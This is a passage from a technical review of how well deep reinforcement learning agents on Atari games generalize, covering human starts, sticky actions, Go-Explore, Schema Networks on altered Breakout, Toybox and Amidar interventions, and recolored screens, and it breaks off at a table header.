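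With human starts, DQN lost 98% of its score in Asterix, while the human reference fell by 11%. DQN also did worse than random play in seven of the 49 games, which had not happened in any game with no-op starts. The time limit cannot explain these losses, because the human-start test allowed more time than the five minutes of the no-op test. But DQN remained strong in Pong and scored more in Demon Attack, where the longer limit probably helped.

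Memorization is one possible cause of the collapses. Another is that the professional had reached parts of the game that DQN seldom saw. Results from Gorila, Nair and colleagues' distributed version of DQN, fit the second explanation. Gorila collected experience from 100 copies of the agent playing in parallel. It beat DQN in 31 games with no-op starts and in 41 with human starts. Nair and colleagues suggest that it generalized better because it had seen many more situations.

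*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* applied the same test to Double DQN, the version that corrects DQN's overestimated values. The figures below are human-normalized scores over the 49 games.

| Agent | Median, no-op starts | Median, human starts | Mean, no-op starts | Mean, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 93.5% | 47.5% | 241.1% | 122.0% |
| Gorila | 96% | 78% | 495% | 259% |
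| Double DQN | 114.7% | 88.4% | 330.3% | 273.1% |

DQN's median fell by about half and Double DQN's by less than a quarter. Van Hasselt and colleagues took this as a sign that Double DQN had found general solutions and was not exploiting determinism. The result is better evidence for the first claim than the second, because Double DQN coped better with unfamiliar positions, but the game still ran deterministically from each of them and the test included no sticky actions. The two kinds of start also differ in their time limits and human reference scores, so the size of each drop is approximate. A tuned Double DQN reached a median of 116.7% with human starts, but it acted at random on only 0.1% of its test decisions, compared with 5% in the no-op test of the standard version.

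Researchers went on using both tests for some years. *Rainbow* (2017), for example, reported every game twice, once with each kind of start.

### Go-Explore: exploit determinism first, then add noise

In November 2018, researchers at Uber AI Labs introduced Go-Explore, an algorithm that uses determinism to help training. It first searches for a good sequence of moves in the deterministic game, then trains a network that can withstand noise.

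The search keeps an archive of places it has reached. To decide what counts as a new place, it shrinks the screen to a gray image of 11 by 8 pixels with only a few levels of brightness, and treats all screens that look the same at that size as one "cell". For each cell it stores the moves that led there, the score so far, and a saved copy of the emulator's state. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a cell from the archive, favoring those that seem promising, such as rarely visited ones.
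2. Return to it by loading the saved state.
3. Take 100 random actions, each with a 95% chance of repeating the one before.
4. Add any new cells, and replace the stored route to an old cell if the new one scores higher, or scores the same in fewer moves.

The search uses no neural network. It produces an open-loop sequence of actions for each cell, which Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge will fail under any randomness. Like other memorized sequences, it can also depend on exact timing. In 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the best sequence used a little-known bug that keeps the player in a treasure room where gems continually reappear. The researchers discarded those sequences before the second phase.

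That phase uses Salimans and Chen's backward training, but replaces the human demonstration with the discovered sequences and adds noise throughout. Learning from a single sequence succeeded in only 40% of attempts. When the researchers gave the network ten sequences from different runs, all five attempts succeeded.

In *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) announced the first results, an average of 35,410 points, over three times the previous record, and 469,209 for a version whose archive used the player's position, room, level and keys. They had trained and tested the networks with no-op starts only. Irpan (2018) objected in a blog post that the previous record came from an agent tested with sticky actions. The 2019 paper met this objection by using both no-op starts and sticky actions in the second phase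 and the final test, where the averages were 43,763 and 666,474.

Irpan objected mainly to the deterministic search, because many problems outside games offer no way to reload an earlier state. He also doubted that adding noise later would always work. In his example, an archer can aim at a tiny bullseye worth 100 points or a wide one worth 50. A search without wind will choose the tiny bullseye, and the second phase must then try to hit it in strong wind, even though the wide one would have been the better choice.

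Ecoffet and colleagues replied that sometimes an agent must learn amid randomness, but often only the finished policy has to withstand it, as with robots trained in simulation. In the second case, they saw no reason to avoid a deterministic simulator. They proposed separate benchmarks for the two kinds of problem. They also pointed out that the second phase rewards the network for its score, not for copying its demonstrations, so it can depart from them. This only partly answers the archery example. Backward training moves to an earlier starting point when the agent can match the demonstration's score, and if that score depended on luck, the agent may be unable to match it in a noisy game.

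Later results were mixed. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to 11 difficult games. In seven of them, the trained networks, tested with sticky actions, scored higher than the deterministic search had. The average score rose from 24,758 to 43,791 in Montezuma's Revenge, but fell from 13,385 to 7,588 in Gravitar and from 3,074 to 2,281 in Venture. Noise may still have lowered scores in the games where the average rose, because each network learned from ten sequences and could follow the best of them, while the search figures are averages over all runs. Training the networks to withstand noise usually took 10 billion frames, compared with the 2 billion that the search took before the researchers extracted its sequences.

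The 2020 paper also introduced a version that trains a network to return to a chosen cell instead of reloading a saved state, so it can deal with randomness from the start. With the extra information about position and room, this version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall, both above the human averages. The version that reloads states reached 1,731,645 and 102,571.

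### Current defaults

The latest version of each ALE game, v5, now uses sticky actions with a probability of 0.25 by default. Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, takes its Atari games from the ALE and has the same default. The older versions, v0 and v4, have different defaults. Gym's *Atari* documentation describes random frame skips on top of sticky actions. Users can turn off the random skips by fixing the number of frames, but the documentation recommends moving to v5 because it follows the practices that Machado and colleagues proposed. Scores on the same Atari game may therefore come from differently randomized environments, and readers can't check this unless papers give the version and settings.

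Several groups adopted sticky actions soon after 2018. *Dopamine* turned them on by default, and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used them in all its experiments, with a repeat probability of 0.25 and the full set of 18 actions. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) still uses them in its comparison of a tree-search method with PPO on 57 games.

Not everyone adopted the change, and it affected who could claim a record. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human reference score in all 57 games of the usual benchmark. Ecoffet and colleagues, who were making a similar claim for Go-Explore, left Agent57 out of their comparison because its tests had been mostly deterministic. They described no-op testing as deprecated and excluded all work that relied on it alone.

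There is also some disagreement about whether sticky actions are a neutral test. Machado and colleagues intended them to leave a game's difficulty unchanged for agents that do not exploit determinism. Hausknecht and Stone had argued that any randomness imposed from outside the game must hurt a learning agent's performance, and the generally lower scores in *Dopamine* are consistent with that. A drop in score under sticky actions can therefore mean that an agent had memorized its moves, or only that the controls have become less reliable. Less reliable controls could explain DQN's 11% loss in Asterix, but the Brute's fall to the level of random play is too large to explain that way.

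## Does a Breakout agent cope when the paddle, walls or ball are moved?

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested whether an A3C agent trained on ordinary Breakout could play rearranged versions without further training. They compared it with their own program, the Schema Network, which learns rules about objects and uses them to plan.

### Four rearranged games

The researchers wrote their own version of Breakout. The player gains points when the ball hits a brick and loses points when it drops below the paddle, so scores can be negative, according to the notes to the released code (Vicarious, *Breakout Environments from Schema Network ICML '17 Paper*).

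The A3C agents trained on the standard game for 200,000 frames. Some received only the color image. Others also received 34 extra image layers, four marking the kind of object at each pixel and 30 marking the parts of the paddle. The Schema Networks trained for 100,000 frames on a smaller game called Mini Breakout, so even the standard game was new to them. Test episodes lasted at most 2,500 frames. The table gives average scores and standard deviations.

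| Version | What changed | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | Not given | Not given | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
| Offset Paddle | The paddle sits a few pixels higher | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Middle Wall | A wall in mid-screen blocks some shots | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Random Target | A group of bricks jumps to a random place after each hit | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
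| Juggling | There are three balls and no bricks | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

The Schema Network hardly dropped a ball in Juggling, where the best possible score is zero. It scored slightly more with the raised paddle than in the standard game, perhaps because the ball had less far to travel and so reached the bricks more often before time ran out. High scores were therefore still possible with the raised paddle, so A3C did not fail there because of an unplayable game.

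Kansky and colleagues also rearranged the bricks. They trained both programs on games in which bricks of six colors added a point and bricks of two colors subtracted one, with the penalty bricks scattered at random. In the test, all the penalty bricks were on one side. The Schema Network averaged 5.77 ± 4.30, while A3C averaged 1.55 ± 6.41 with object data and −3.80 ± 7.55 without it. The researchers concluded that only the Schema Network aimed for the better side, but these scores overlap much more than those for the raised paddle.

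### How a Schema Network learns and plans

A Schema Network takes objects as input, so another program must first identify them in the image. Kansky and colleagues treated each pixel of each object as a separate entity with 53 yes-or-no attributes: 21 for the parts of a brick, 30 for the parts of the paddle, one for walls and one for the ball. The blogger borea17, who reconstructed the method, describes the image parser as handcrafted and its output as effectively an image with 53 layers.

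A schema is a small rule that predicts an attribute or a reward one step ahead. Vicarious' *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), the company's own account of the work, gives the example of a rule that the paddle will move left if the player chooses "left" and the space on that side is empty. A schema applies only if all its conditions hold, but a single schema is enough to make a prediction:

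schema = condition₁ AND condition₂ AND …

attribute at the next step = schema₁ OR schema₂ OR … OR self-transition

The self-transition keeps an object in place unless a schema predicts that it will move.

The program learns its schemas from recorded play by trying to minimize

share of wrong predictions + C × number of conditions,

where C sets the penalty for complicated rules. Finding the best set of rules is infeasible in a game of this size, so the program adds one at a time. It picks an event that its current rules miss, such as a bounce, and looks for conditions that cover this event and as many other missed events as possible, without ever predicting something that did not happen. Then it removes any condition it can do without. Suppose the ball bounced off the paddle once beside the left wall and once in open space. A rule that covers both bounces cannot require a wall on the left,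 but it can require a piece of paddle under the ball.

This procedure fails if the same situation has different outcomes, so the researchers removed such contradictions from the data. They also kept the game deterministic. Vicarious argued that Schema Networks do not rely on memorization and so did not need the ALE's added randomness, but acknowledged that deterministic games were easier for its learning algorithm.

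To choose its actions, the program applies the rules forward over a fixed number of steps and marks every reward that might be within reach. Some of these rewards may be impossible to reach, for example because they would require the same object to be in two places at once. The program therefore takes the earliest marked reward and works backward through the rules to find actions that would lead to it. If there are none, it tries the next reward. It also looks for a way to avoid as many losses as possible, then carries out the actions and plans again.

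The rules still work when the paddle is moved because their conditions describe an object's immediate surroundings, and the program applies each rule everywhere on the screen. If the paddle is five pixels higher, the bounce rule predicts a bounce five pixels higher, and the planner finds that the paddle must arrive sooner. A3C's network maps the picture directly to an action, so it needs more training if the right action for a picture changes.

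The experiment does not show which part of the Schema Network's design mattered most, because the network differed from A3C in its input, its learned rules and its planning. Giving A3C object data partly tested the effect of the input, but the benefit was unclear. A3C's average score rose by 10.5 points, about half a standard deviation, with the raised paddle and fell slightly in Middle Wall.

### Was the comparison fair to A3C?

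Vicarious says that A3C had reached "expert scores" on the standard game but gives no figure, so readers can't calculate how much its score fell when the paddle moved. A3C trained for 200,000 frames, which is less than an hour of play and a thousandth of the 200 million frames usual in Atari research. The A3C figures are averages of the best two of five training runs, while the Schema Network figures cover all five. This choice favors A3C, but it also suggests that some of the A3C runs went badly. The paper reports that A3C learned Mini Breakout less reliably than the Schema Network did.

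The company's account includes a baseline for another game, its own version of Space Invaders, which has a maximum score of 50. When the bunkers that shelter the player were 3% higher, A3C's average score fell 22%, from 44.2 to 34.5, while the Schema Network's fell 2%, from 46.5 to 45.4.

*Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) describes an A3C agent that scored more than 400 points in ordinary Breakout but at most 3 in altered versions, so short training cannot fully explain A3C's failures in the game.

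In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) tested agents on the original Atari game. They trained Rainbow-IQN, a successor to DQN, for the usual 200 million steps with sticky actions. They then switched to variants Atari had built into the cartridge, including one with a paddle a quarter narrower and one called Breakthru, where the ball goes through bricks instead of bouncing off them. For comparison, they trained other agents from scratch on each variant.

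| Version of Breakout | Agent trained on the standard game | Agent trained on this version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 264.60 | 264.60 |
| Narrower paddle | 86.12 | 155.80 |
| Breakthru | 316.54 | 386.30 |
| Breakthru with the narrower paddle | 260.52 | 353.20 |

The standard agent's score fell by 67% with the narrower paddle. Part of this loss occurred because the game was harder, since even the agents that had practiced with the narrower paddle averaged only 155.80. But higher scores were possible, as the standard agent reached 198.12 after Rusu and colleagues trained it for another 10 million steps with the narrower paddle. Much of the original loss was therefore a failure to adjust to the new paddle.

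How much the score fell also depended on the game's rules. In Breakthru, the narrower paddle lowered the standard agent's score by only 18%. The ball in that game passes through the wall and can break several bricks on one trip, so the player needs fewer returns to score the same points. The rules may also have magnified A3C's losses in the Vicarious game, where each missed ball also reduced the score.

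*Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov, 2020) comes closest to replicating the Schema Network. It describes an independently written, modified version that learns separate rules for what appears and what disappears at each pixel. After training on Breakout with one ball, the program had a similar average score with two balls, without further training. This supports the claim that local rules can transfer, but the researchers did not move the paddle or test another agent on the two-ball game. In some episodes, the program broke through to the top wall and then could not detect another reward within its planning range, so it left some bricks standing.

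Critics of the 2017 paper focused on what the Schema Network had achieved. In gotcha!'s *This New Atari-Playing AI Wants to Dethrone DeepMind*, Chris Nicholson of the AI company Skymind asks for evidence beyond several versions of Breakout. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence objects that a robot in an apartment, unlike an Atari player, does not see the whole scene. Neither objection concerns why A3C failed with the raised paddle.

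### Toybox: games that researchers can edit while they run

In *Toybox*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) introduced a set of Atari games that they rewrote from scratch so that trained agents could be tested in altered versions. The longer *Toybox* paper by Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) covers Breakout, Space Invaders and Amidar, a maze game in which they changed how the enemies move.

In the ALE, an experimenter who wants to move the ball must work out which bytes of the console's memory hold its position. Toybox stores this information under readable names. One record holds the settings for an episode, such as the layout of the board, and another holds everything that can change between frames. A researcher can pause the game at any moment, export its state, edit it with a short Python program and resume play. Toybox then draws the screen from the edited state, so the picture matches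 the objects.

Toybox does not reproduce the original games exactly, because their source code is not available. To check whether the differences were tolerable, Tosch and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three algorithms, including A2C and PPO, on the Toybox and ALE versions. The scores and rankings were broadly similar for Breakout and Amidar. The Space Invaders scores were not comparable because Toybox has only the first level of that game.

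### New launch angles

An agent that has learned to return the ball should be able to do so whatever direction the ball starts in. To test this, Foley and colleagues launched the ball at 72 angles, five degrees apart, only a few of which had appeared in training. They played 30 games at each angle. In each game, the agent had one life, up to four minutes of game time and a single wall of bricks worth 432 points.

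The researchers tested two PPO agents, one trained for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. In the ordinary game, which has two walls and a maximum score of 864, they averaged 407 and 777 points respectively. Both coped with most launch angles, though their scores varied widely from game to game. The agent with more training was more robust, and cleared the whole wall at least once at every launch angle except horizontal.

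Neither agent scored when the ball started out moving horizontally, but no player could have, because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounces between the side walls forever without reaching the bricks or the paddle. The agent with more training also had trouble with vertical launches. It sometimes kept hitting the ball with the exact center of the paddle, which sent it straight up and down the middle without breaking any more bricks.

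This test is easier than the number of angles suggests. Foley and colleagues note that the ball travels at many angles during ordinary play, so an agent that never trained on a particular launch angle might still have seen the ball travel at that angle later in a game. In Atari's Breakout, the ball's return angle depends on where it hits the paddle. If Toybox works the same way, the agent may have to return only one unusual ball before normal play resumes.

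### Nearly finished tunnels

DQN's tunnel through the Breakout wall is perhaps the best-known sign of strategy in an Atari agent. If an agent digs tunnels on purpose, it should quickly finish one that has only a single brick left to clear. The Toybox researchers tested this for every brick on the board. They removed all the other bricks in its column and timed how long the agent took to hit it.

Median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps. The agent trained for 50 million steps quickly cleared a column near the center. It took somewhat longer to clear the column to the left and some bricks in the upper left, while most of the remaining bricks took about equally long. The other agent favored the right side. Both agents sent the ball to their usual places regardless of how the board looked, and Foley and colleagues rejected the idea that the agents were looking for tunnels to exploit. When only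 one brick remained on the board, the agents were also slow to hit it in many positions, although longer training made more of these positions easy to reach.

The results are evidence against a general tunneling strategy in these two agents, but they do not show that DQN never dug tunnels. An agent that always aims at the same part of the wall will open a tunnel there and benefit from it, even if it does not recognize tunnels elsewhere. The test also did not include human players, so it is unclear how quickly a skilled person could have hit the same bricks.

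In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked for a response to tunnels inside an A2C agent using saliency maps, which color the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. On one Breakout screen, the map highlighted a tunnel, which could suggest that the agent was aiming at it. They then used Toybox to slide the whole wall sideways. The highlighting weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern, so the network's response depended on where the tunnel was. This agrees with the timing tests, although Atrey and colleagues warn that saliency maps cannot establish why an agent acts in a particular way.

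### Why was a raised paddle worse than a new launch angle?

The PPO agents in Toybox trained for 10 or 50 million steps, while the A3C agents at Vicarious trained for only 200,000 frames. Longer training probably explains some of the difference in their results, since the agent trained for 50 million steps handled new launches better than the one trained for 10 million. But Rainbow-IQN trained for 200 million steps and still lost two-thirds of its score with a narrower paddle.

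An unusual launch is also closer to what the agent met in training than a raised paddle is. During ordinary play the ball arrives from many directions, and an agent that could return it from only a few would score badly. Training therefore rewards some flexibility about the ball's path but not about the paddle, whose height and width never vary. A raised paddle also affects every return, while an unusual launch may affect only the first.

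Testing Toybox's PPO agent, which trained for 50 million steps, with a raised paddle would help separate these explanations, but neither Toybox paper reports doing so. If the agent kept most of its score, short training would become the more likely reason for A3C's failure in Vicarious's test. If it also failed, the more likely reason would be that the paddle's height never changed during training.

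## What happens in positions the agent could never have reached?

Raising the paddle in Breakout puts the agent in an unreachable state, one that ordinary play can never produce. In *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built a framework for testing agents in such states and applied it to Amidar, a maze game also included in Toybox. Their DQN agent performed almost as well after 20 random moves, but it often stood still when a few stretches of the maze were already filled in.

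### Repetition, interpolation and extrapolation

Witty and colleagues sort a game's valid positions by how an agent could get into them from the normal start.

| Kind of position | How an agent could get there | Name for good performance there |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | By following its own policy | Repetition |
| Off-policy | Only by following some other policy | Interpolation |
| Unreachable | No policy leads there, but the game's rules still determine what happens next | Extrapolation |

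A position counts as on-policy or off-policy only if the relevant policy reaches it with a probability above some very small threshold. The requirement that the rules still apply excludes inputs such as a screen of random pixels, which nobody would expect an Amidar agent to handle.

Good performance means meeting two conditions:

|estimated value − actual value| < δ

best possible value − actual value < β

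The actual value is the return the agent collects from a position when it follows its own policy. The estimated value is its network's prediction of that return, and the best possible value is the return from perfect play. The thresholds δ and β are small positive numbers. An agent is good at repetition if both conditions hold in every on-policy position. They must hold in every off-policy position for interpolation and in every unreachable position for extrapolation. In both cases they must also hold for every first action the agent might take, so it has to recover even from a poor one.

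Witty and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small grid world. The agent starts on a fixed square and moves right, up and right, or down and right at each step until it reaches a goal worth one point. The squares on its usual route are on-policy, and the other squares it could have reached are off-policy. Because every move goes right, it can never enter the upper left corner, the lower left corner or a pocket behind a wall. An agent placed in the upper left corner could still reach the goal, so it is reasonable to test it there.

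Suppose an agent in this world keeps a table with a separate value for each square and action. With enough exploration, it could learn the correct values for every reachable square. It would then be good at both repetition and interpolation. Few people would say it generalizes, though, because nothing it learns about one square affects its estimate for another, and only a test in the unreachable corner would reveal this.

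Unreachable positions are also useful for testing an agent that another company trained, because the tester may not know which off-policy positions the agent has practiced. No-op starts, human starts and sticky actions all lead to positions the agent could have seen in training, but an unreachable position is certain to be new.

### An editable copy of Amidar

In Amidar, the player moves along the lines of a grid and earns points the first time it crosses each segment. Five enemies also travel along the lines, and touching one kills the player. Witty and colleagues wrote a nearly faithful copy called Intervenidar, in which an experimenter can move the player or the enemies, redraw the lines, and choose which of the 88 segments are already filled. The enemies' positions follow a fixed timetable, regardless of what the player does.

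The agent was a DQN with several later improvements, including the correction from Double DQN and a replay memory that favors experiences the network predicted badly. It chose among five movement actions and trained for about 50 million actions, by which time its reward had stopped rising. The researchers then tested it with five changes, each made before play began:

- They removed between one and four enemies.
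- They shifted one enemy between 1 and 20 steps along its route.
- They added one vertical segment in a random place.
- They filled between one and four segments that did not touch each other.
- They started the player on a random free tile, with at least one tile between it and any enemy.

Each change affects a single part of the latent state, so the experimenter knows what caused any loss of reward. But a position from the middle of a person's game differs from the agent's own positions in many ways at once. For comparison, the researchers included such positions, positions from other trained agents, and positions reached by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions mid-game.

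They measured the total reward that the agent collected and its value-estimate error:

value-estimate error = estimated value − actual value

If the network predicts a return of 20 and the agent collects 5, the error is 15. Reward alone can mislead because a low reward isn't always the agent's mistake. When an enemy is about to catch the player and no move can prevent it, a good network would predict a low reward. But Littman, a member of the team, notes in the slides *Assessing the Robustness of Deep RL Algorithms* that an agent may correctly predict what it will do and still do badly.

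### Small changes, large losses

The detailed figures appear in *Building an Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Lee, 2020), a thesis proposal by another member of the team. The table gives reward as a percentage of what the agent earned in the ordinary game, and error as a percentage of the reward earned in the same test.

| Test | Kind of position | Reward | Value-estimate error |
|---|---|---|---|
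| 10 random actions | Off-policy | 100% | 1% |
| 20 random actions | Off-policy | 94% | 3% |
| Taking over from another agent | Off-policy | 15% | 31% |
| Taking over from a person | Off-policy | 9% | 67% |
| Segment added | Unreachable | 62% | 1% |
| Enemies removed | Unreachable | 38% | 8% |
| One enemy shifted | Unreachable | 35% | 8% |
| Segments filled | Unreachable | 10% | 49% |
| Player's start moved | Unreachable | 6% | 143% |

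In one example, filling a single segment cut the reward to about a tenth, even though it left the agent with less of the board to cover. The researchers watched games with filled segments or a moved start and saw the agent mostly standing still. It often died without crossing a single segment.

Replaying the agent's moves from an ordinary game would have scored higher than the agent did in these two tests. The enemies move on a fixed schedule, so with some of them gone, the same moves would have been just as safe and filled the same segments. With segments already filled, those moves would have lost only the points for those segments. The agent earned 38% and 10%, so it cannot have been following a fixed sequence of moves and must have reacted wrongly to the changed screen. Its recovery from random actions also rules out a fixed sequence, although DQN takes random actions throughout training,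 so small detours were probably familiar.

The agent seems to have relied on parts of the screen that are irrelevant to the right move. Littman's slides include a saliency map for the Amidar agent, which highlights the player and the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues saw the same pattern in an A2C agent and used Toybox to change the displayed score during play. They froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or kept replacing it with a random number. The displayed score has no effect on the game, but all four changes affected the agent's total reward, usually because it died early. The resets and random numbers clearly made it play worse. One hypothesis they considered was that the agent had learned a lookup table from scores to actions, since the score could act as a progress counter in a deterministic game.

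Littman's slides rank repetition, interpolation and extrapolation from the weakest test to the strongest, but the rewards do not follow that order. The agent did much worse after taking over from a person, in a position it could have reached, than with an extra segment on the board. The person may have left less of the board to fill, which would lower the reward for any player. However, the network also predicted considerably more reward than the agent went on to earn. A game like Amidar has so many reachable positions that most never occur in training, and these may be as unfamiliar to the agent as unreachable ones.

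### Overvaluing the unfamiliar

The network consistently overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable positions. In the ordinary game, its errors were small and split about equally between overestimates and underestimates. (Lee's table shows overestimates as negative numbers, though by definition they should be positive.) Witty and colleagues found that reward was low where the error was high, and concluded that the agent's ability to choose good actions was related to its ability to judge a position.

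The researchers divided each error by the reward from the same test, so part of this relationship arises because a low reward makes the error look larger. As a share of the reward in the ordinary game, the error ranged from under 1% with an added segment to about 9% with a moved start, which was still the largest. The range in the table is much wider, from 1% to 143%. The correlation also does not establish that bad estimates caused the bad moves, because a network that gave every opening position its usual value would show large errors wherever the agent failed.

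The errors may still be useful as a warning. Littman reports that large prediction errors also coincided with failure in CoinRun, a platform game with many different levels. Witty and colleagues also compared activity in the network's last layer on test and training screens. The changes that reduced reward the most produced activity furthest from anything in training.

Researchers still use the framework to discuss misplaced optimism. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) study agents that must act in situations where they never see the reward and have to predict it. They call wrong predictions of the reward overgeneralization and relate it to extrapolation in unreachable states. To counter it, they train several reward models and choose actions according to the most pessimistic ones.

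### Did different training help?

The researchers tried to make the agent more robust by varying its experience, shrinking its network or stopping its training early. The table gives rewards as percentages of what the standard agent earned in the ordinary game. The last column shows agents that trained on the changed game.

| Game | Standard agent | Stopped after 40 million actions | 50 random opening actions | Half-size final layers | Trained on this change |
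|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 96% | 106% | 103% | – |
| Segment added | 62% | 67% | 77% | 60% | 94% |
| Enemies removed | 38% | 42% | 66% | 50% | 14% |
| One enemy shifted | 35% | 40% | 62% | 47% | 74% |
| Segments filled | 10% | 10% | 19% | 12% | 77% |
| Player's start moved | 6% | 5% | 12% | 8% | 90% |

Varied experience helped most. An agent that began every training episode with 50 random actions still trained only in reachable positions, but it earned nearly twice as much as the standard agent in four of the five changed games and slightly more in the ordinary one. Its rewards in the changed games were still low, and with a moved start it earned only 12%. Littman writes in his slides that diverse training "helps a bit".

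Smaller networks had mixed results. Halving the fully connected layers, which combine the features that earlier layers extract from the image, helped in every changed game except the one with an added segment. Removing one of the convolutional layers that extract those features helped more in the changed games, raising the reward with enemies removed to 59%, but lowered the reward by 13% in the ordinary game. Halving the number of features in each convolutional layer made the agent do worse than the standard one in four of the five changed games and no better in the other.

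The last 10 million training actions raised the reward in the ordinary game by 4 points and lowered it in three of the changed games by 4 or 5 points. Witty and colleagues take this as a sign that training until the reward stops rising reduces generalization. The evidence is weak, because they describe only one agent for each setting and differences of this size could be due to chance.

They also tested whether the sturdier agents had learned more useful visual features. They froze each agent's convolutional layers and retrained the rest of the network for 25 million steps in a game where the enemies moved by different rules. The agents with random openings did not consistently do better after retraining, even though they had done better in the changed games.

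Later work supports varied openings and suggests why they help. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) start each training episode with an exploration phase of random length and train the agent only on what happens afterwards. This improved results in unreachable settings in a grid of four rooms, a first-person maze and simulated control tasks, though they did not test Atari games. They argue that an agent that sees only its best route can learn shortcuts, such as relying on a background color that always appears when the correct move is "up". Training on extra positions breaks this link, but it helps less if the agent learns inaccurate values for them. In the four rooms, agents that simply explored more throughout training visited a larger share of the positions but generalized less well.

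### Were the changed games simply harder?

A low reward might mean only that a change made the game harder. The last column of the table is for agents that had practiced the change, and their rewards help show how much harder it made the game. With a moved start, the practiced agent earned 90% of the ordinary reward and the standard agent earned 6%. With filled segments, they earned 77% and 10%. Difficulty can therefore explain only a small part of the two worst losses. It could explain more of the loss with a shifted enemy, where the practiced agent earned only 74%.

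Difficulty can't explain the result for removed enemies. The agent that trained on this change earned 14%, less than half as much as the standard agent, which had never seen it. The agent with random openings earned 66%. Because the remaining enemies follow their usual schedule, the standard agent would have earned about 100% by repeating its usual moves.

Neither Lee nor Witty and colleagues explain the figure. A failed training run is a more plausible explanation than variety in the training games, which is unconvincing because there are only 30 ways to remove between one and four of five enemies, and other agents learned well with many more possible starting tiles or combinations of filled segments. When Tosch and colleagues trained ten agents with the same algorithm on Breakout, one averaged less than 2 points in every trial. Repeating the Amidar run with several random seeds would show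 whether something similar happened there. Until someone does, the 14% is not evidence of how hard the game is without some of its enemies. The 66% earned by the agent with random openings is a better guide, and it shows that at least part of the standard agent's loss was avoidable.

### Enemies that leave their routes

*Measuring and characterizing generalization in deep reinforcement learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the study, draws its conclusions about DQNs in particular. Toybox's Amidar test checked whether an agent trained with A2C had learned to avoid enemies or only where they would be.

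Moving an enemy closer to the player would not have answered this. Toybox's enemies normally follow a timetable too, so a displaced enemy jumps back to its scheduled place on the next step. Tosch and colleagues therefore changed the rule that the enemies follow. They compared the timetable from training with three alternatives:

- The enemies travel diagonally across the board and turn back at its edges, which is how descriptions of the original game say they move.
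- The enemies turn in a random direction at each junction.
- The enemies wander at random until the player is in their line of sight, then give chase.

From the usual start, the agent made progress under all four rules because the enemies begin far from the player. It had fewer chances to score as they closed in. The researchers then started the enemies close to the player and were surprised at how well the agent did. It did well because it used up its jumps at the beginning of the game, when the enemies were all around it. A jump lets the player pass an enemy unharmed, but the number of jumps is limited.

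With jumping disabled, the agent did about as well as before from the usual start. When the enemies started nearby, it died quickly under every rule except the timetable, under which they went straight back to their usual places. Tosch and colleagues concluded that agents had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies "so much as memorize their observed paths". The early jumps are only weak evidence against this, because they could have been a response to danger or a habit from the ordinary opening, and the researchers did not test which.

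The test had no control like the one in Intervenidar. No agent trained against the new enemies, and no person played from the crowded start without jumps, so the agent may have died quickly in some cases because the changed game is hard for anyone. But it also died quickly when the enemies moved at random, which should make them easier to escape than enemies that chase it.

Atrey and colleagues found further evidence, though weaker than the deaths in Toybox, that their own A2C agent was not judging how close the enemies were. Over 1,000 frames, they found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, although people who watched the saliency maps had the impression that enemies lit up as they approached. The researchers then moved enemies nearer to the player or further away, which had almost no effect on saliency.

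## What happens when colors, backgrounds or image quality change?

When only the picture changes, the best action stays the same, but an agent may still fail because its policy depends on the numbers its network receives. A new color can change those numbers a lot or not at all.

### What a recolored screen looks like in gray

Most of the agents in these tests see only shades of gray. The usual conversion is a weighted sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255:

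gray = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

A red pixel of (200, 0, 0) has a gray value of 0.299 × 200 = 59.8, and a green pixel of (0, 102, 0) has a gray value of 0.587 × 102 = 59.9. Both round to 60. If an experimenter repaints a wall from this red to this green, most people will notice at once, but an agent that receives the screen in grayscale will get the same picture as before. An unchanged score would therefore not be evidence of robustness. The agent also couldn't see a ball of this red on a background of this green, though a person easily could, so a collapse in its score would reveal little about its policy.

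Making a whole screen slightly brighter changes nearly all of the 7,056 pixel values in an 84 by 84 image, even though a person hardly notices the difference.

### Recolored objects

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained PPO, DQN and C51 agents on ordinary games for 40 million frames, then tested them on recolored versions without further training. C51 is a relative of DQN that predicts the probabilities of different returns instead of their average. The recolored games came from HackAtari, a collection of altered ALE games that also supplies the color changes in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). The table gives scores before and after each change.

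| Game and change | DQN | C51 | PPO | PPO, objects as white boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
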